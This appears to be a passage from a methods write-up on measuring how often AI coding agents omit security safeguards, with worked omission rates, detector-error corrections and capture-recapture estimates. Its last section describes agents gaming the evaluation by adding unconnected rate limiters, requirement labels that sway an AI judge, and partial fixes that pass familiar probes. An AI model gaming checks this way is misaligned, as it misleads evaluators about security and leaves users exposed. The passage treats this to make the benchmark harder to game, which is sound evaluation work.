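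Safeguards that an evaluator deletes can be easier to find than ones an agent never wrote. If the evaluator removes a call to `check_owner` but leaves the function and its comment, the leftovers will alert a reviewer. An agent that never wrote any ownership code would leave no such trace. A tool that compares routes should detect when one route loses its check, but would probably detect nothing if all of them did. The evaluator should test deletion from one route and from all routes, and report the results separately.

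Weakened safeguards are a harder test than deleted ones. Yang and colleagues altered real fixes so that the original attack worked again, for example by making the code record a failed check and carry on. Of 31 such cases, Claude Code flagged 27, Codex CLI 30 and FLINT 24.

### Scoring twenty apps

Suppose an agent builds 20 apps, all with private entries and password logins. In 12 of them, the browser automatically attaches the login to requests, so those 12 also need CSRF protection.

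| Safeguard | Apps where it applies | Absent | Omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership check | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Cap on login attempts | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Password hashing | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| CSRF protection | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| All four | 72 | 34 | 47% |

The overall rate can have two values. Dividing all the absences by all the applicable cases gives

34 / 72 = 47%,

while averaging the four rates gives

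(30% + 90% + 5% + 75%) / 4 = 50%.

The 47% average gives CSRF protection less weight because it applies to fewer apps, while the 50% average weights all safeguards equally. Either is reasonable if the evaluator chooses it beforehand, but the rates for individual safeguards are more informative, since this agent almost always hashes passwords and almost never limits login attempts.

If the evaluator wrongly expected CSRF protection in all 20 apps, it would probably also count an omission for each of the eight that don't need it. The omission rate would then be 17 of 20, or 85%, even though the agent's code was no worse.

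Now suppose the agent builds the same apps from prompts that request each safeguard by name, and 4 of the 72 safeguards are missing (6%). The gap of 42 percentage points reflects the agent's default behaviour more than any inability to write the code. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* makes the same distinction between failing to implement a requirement and failing to guess that it existed. The comparison doesn't show why the agent left out safeguards that weren't requested, because naming a safeguard both requests it and tells the agent that it applies.

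Safeguards that exist but don't work need to be recorded in a separate column. If 34 of 72 safeguards are absent and 5 of the other 38 don't work, the omission rate is still 47%, but 39 of the 72 cases (54%) lack working protection. Singh and colleagues gave half a point for a partial safeguard. Under that rule, two login limits that an attacker can bypass could score as much as one that works.

The evaluator should also report how many apps contained needless safeguards. Otherwise an agent could reach an omission rate of zero by adding every protection to every app, including logins for apps that don't need them. The evaluator should report how many apps failed their functional tests as well, because an agent may fail mostly on the complicated apps that need the most protection, and an omission rate that covers only working apps leaves those out.

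### Correcting the rate for detection errors

If *r* is the true omission rate, a detector will report an absence in a share of cases equal to

*r* × sensitivity + (1 − *r*) × (1 − specificity).

The first part consists of real absences that the detector finds, and the second of false alarms. Solving for the true rate gives

*r* = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

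Suppose the 50% average came from a detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected rate is

(0.50 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 53%.

The correction is small here because the missed absences and the false alarms partly cancel out. It can matter more for individual safeguards. The reported 5% for password hashing corrects to zero, because a detector with this specificity would raise about one false alarm in 20 apps even if all of them hashed their passwords. Someone should check the one flagged app before the result is published. The reported 90% for login limits corrects to 100%.

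A detector may be good at finding missing login limits and poor at finding missing ownership checks, so each safeguard needs its own sensitivity and specificity. These estimates are also uncertain. If the sensitivity of 0.90 comes from finding 18 of 20 deleted safeguards, the true value could plausibly be from about 0.70 to 0.97. The corrected omission rate would then range from 69% down to 49%, even if the specificity were known exactly.

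### Estimating what both reviewers missed

Evaluators can't always test their detectors by deleting safeguards, for example when they audit existing apps. They can instead have two reviewers search independently, then estimate how many missing safeguards both overlooked. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations.

Suppose one reviewer finds 30 real absences in a set of apps, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 18 of the first reviewer's 30, or 60%. If that reviewer found 60% of all absences, the total is

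24 / 0.60 = 40.

Together the reviewers found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different absences, so about four remain.

This estimate assumes that the two reviewers find missing safeguards independently, which is seldom true. Both will tend to notice a missing login check and overlook a missing cap on a rarely used route. Suppose there are ten more missing safeguards that neither reviewer would think of. Their lists wouldn't change, so the estimate would still be 40 when the real number was 50. Shared blind spots make the estimate too low, and two AI reviewers running on the same model probably share many of them. A person and an AI, or a reviewer and a set of probes, would be a better pair.

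False alarms distort the estimate in the other direction. If each reviewer's list contains several, the lists overlap less and the estimate rises, so someone needs to confirm the findings before calculating it.

### Why the uncertainty depends on the number of apps

The 34 absences come from 72 cases, but the cases aren't 72 independent pieces of evidence. An agent that treats one app as a quick prototype may leave out several safeguards at once. If the cases were independent, the margin of error for the 47% would be

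1.96 × √(0.47 × 0.53 / 72) ≈ 12 percentage points.

With an average of 3.6 cases per app and a correlation of 0.3 between cases in the same app, the margin grows by a factor of about

√(1 + (3.6 − 1) × 0.3) ≈ 1.33,

which makes it 15 points. The evaluator doesn't have to guess the correlation. A computer can draw 20 apps at random from the 20, allowing repeats, and recalculate the omission rate from all the safeguards in the drawn apps. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the results gives a reasonable range.

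If the 20 apps are five builds from each of four prompts, apps from the same prompt will resemble each other, so the computer should draw whole prompts instead of individual apps. Four prompts are too few for a reliable range. Building one app from each of 20 prompts would usually give a more precise overall rate, though the evaluator needs some repeated builds to see how much results vary between runs of the same prompt.

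In Andročec's experiment, the security paragraph multiplied the odds that a scanner finding was severe by about 1.7, mostly because of the extra packages that agents installed. One statistical model gave a range of 1.53 to 1.91. Another, which calculated the errors by specification, gave almost the same estimate but a range about three times as wide, from 1.23 to 2.40. Andročec relied on the wider range.

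### How developers could game a published checklist

If an evaluator publishes the list of safeguards, the maker of a coding agent can copy it into the agent's standing instructions. The agent will then add a limit on login attempts and CSRF protection to every app, which benefits users. But the benchmark no longer measures whether the agent adds safeguards without being told to, and its score is weak evidence about safeguards that aren't on the list.

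An agent can raise its score without helping users. It can write a rate limiter and never connect it, and a text search may still count it as a safeguard. It can also write comments that influence an AI judge. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, the models often labelled their code with the identifiers of the requirements it was supposed to meet, and in 2 of 371 verdicts the AI judge gave such a label as a reason for passing the code. These labels weren't attempts to cheat, but a model rewarded in training for passing could learn to add them without the protection. Removing comments before the review and relying on probes wherever possible would prevent much of this.

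An agent can also learn to pass a familiar probe without adding a complete safeguard. If the login test always sends 150 guesses to one account, the agent can pass by limiting guesses per account, which doesn't stop an attacker who tries one common password on each of 150 accounts. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* hides some of its tests from the model, and the hidden tests cover different kinds of behaviour or attack from the visible ones, not just different details.

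An evaluator could publish the method and some example apps and safeguards but keep the rest private. If an agent then omits 10% of the published safeguards and 45% of equally common private ones, its developers have probably taught it the published list.
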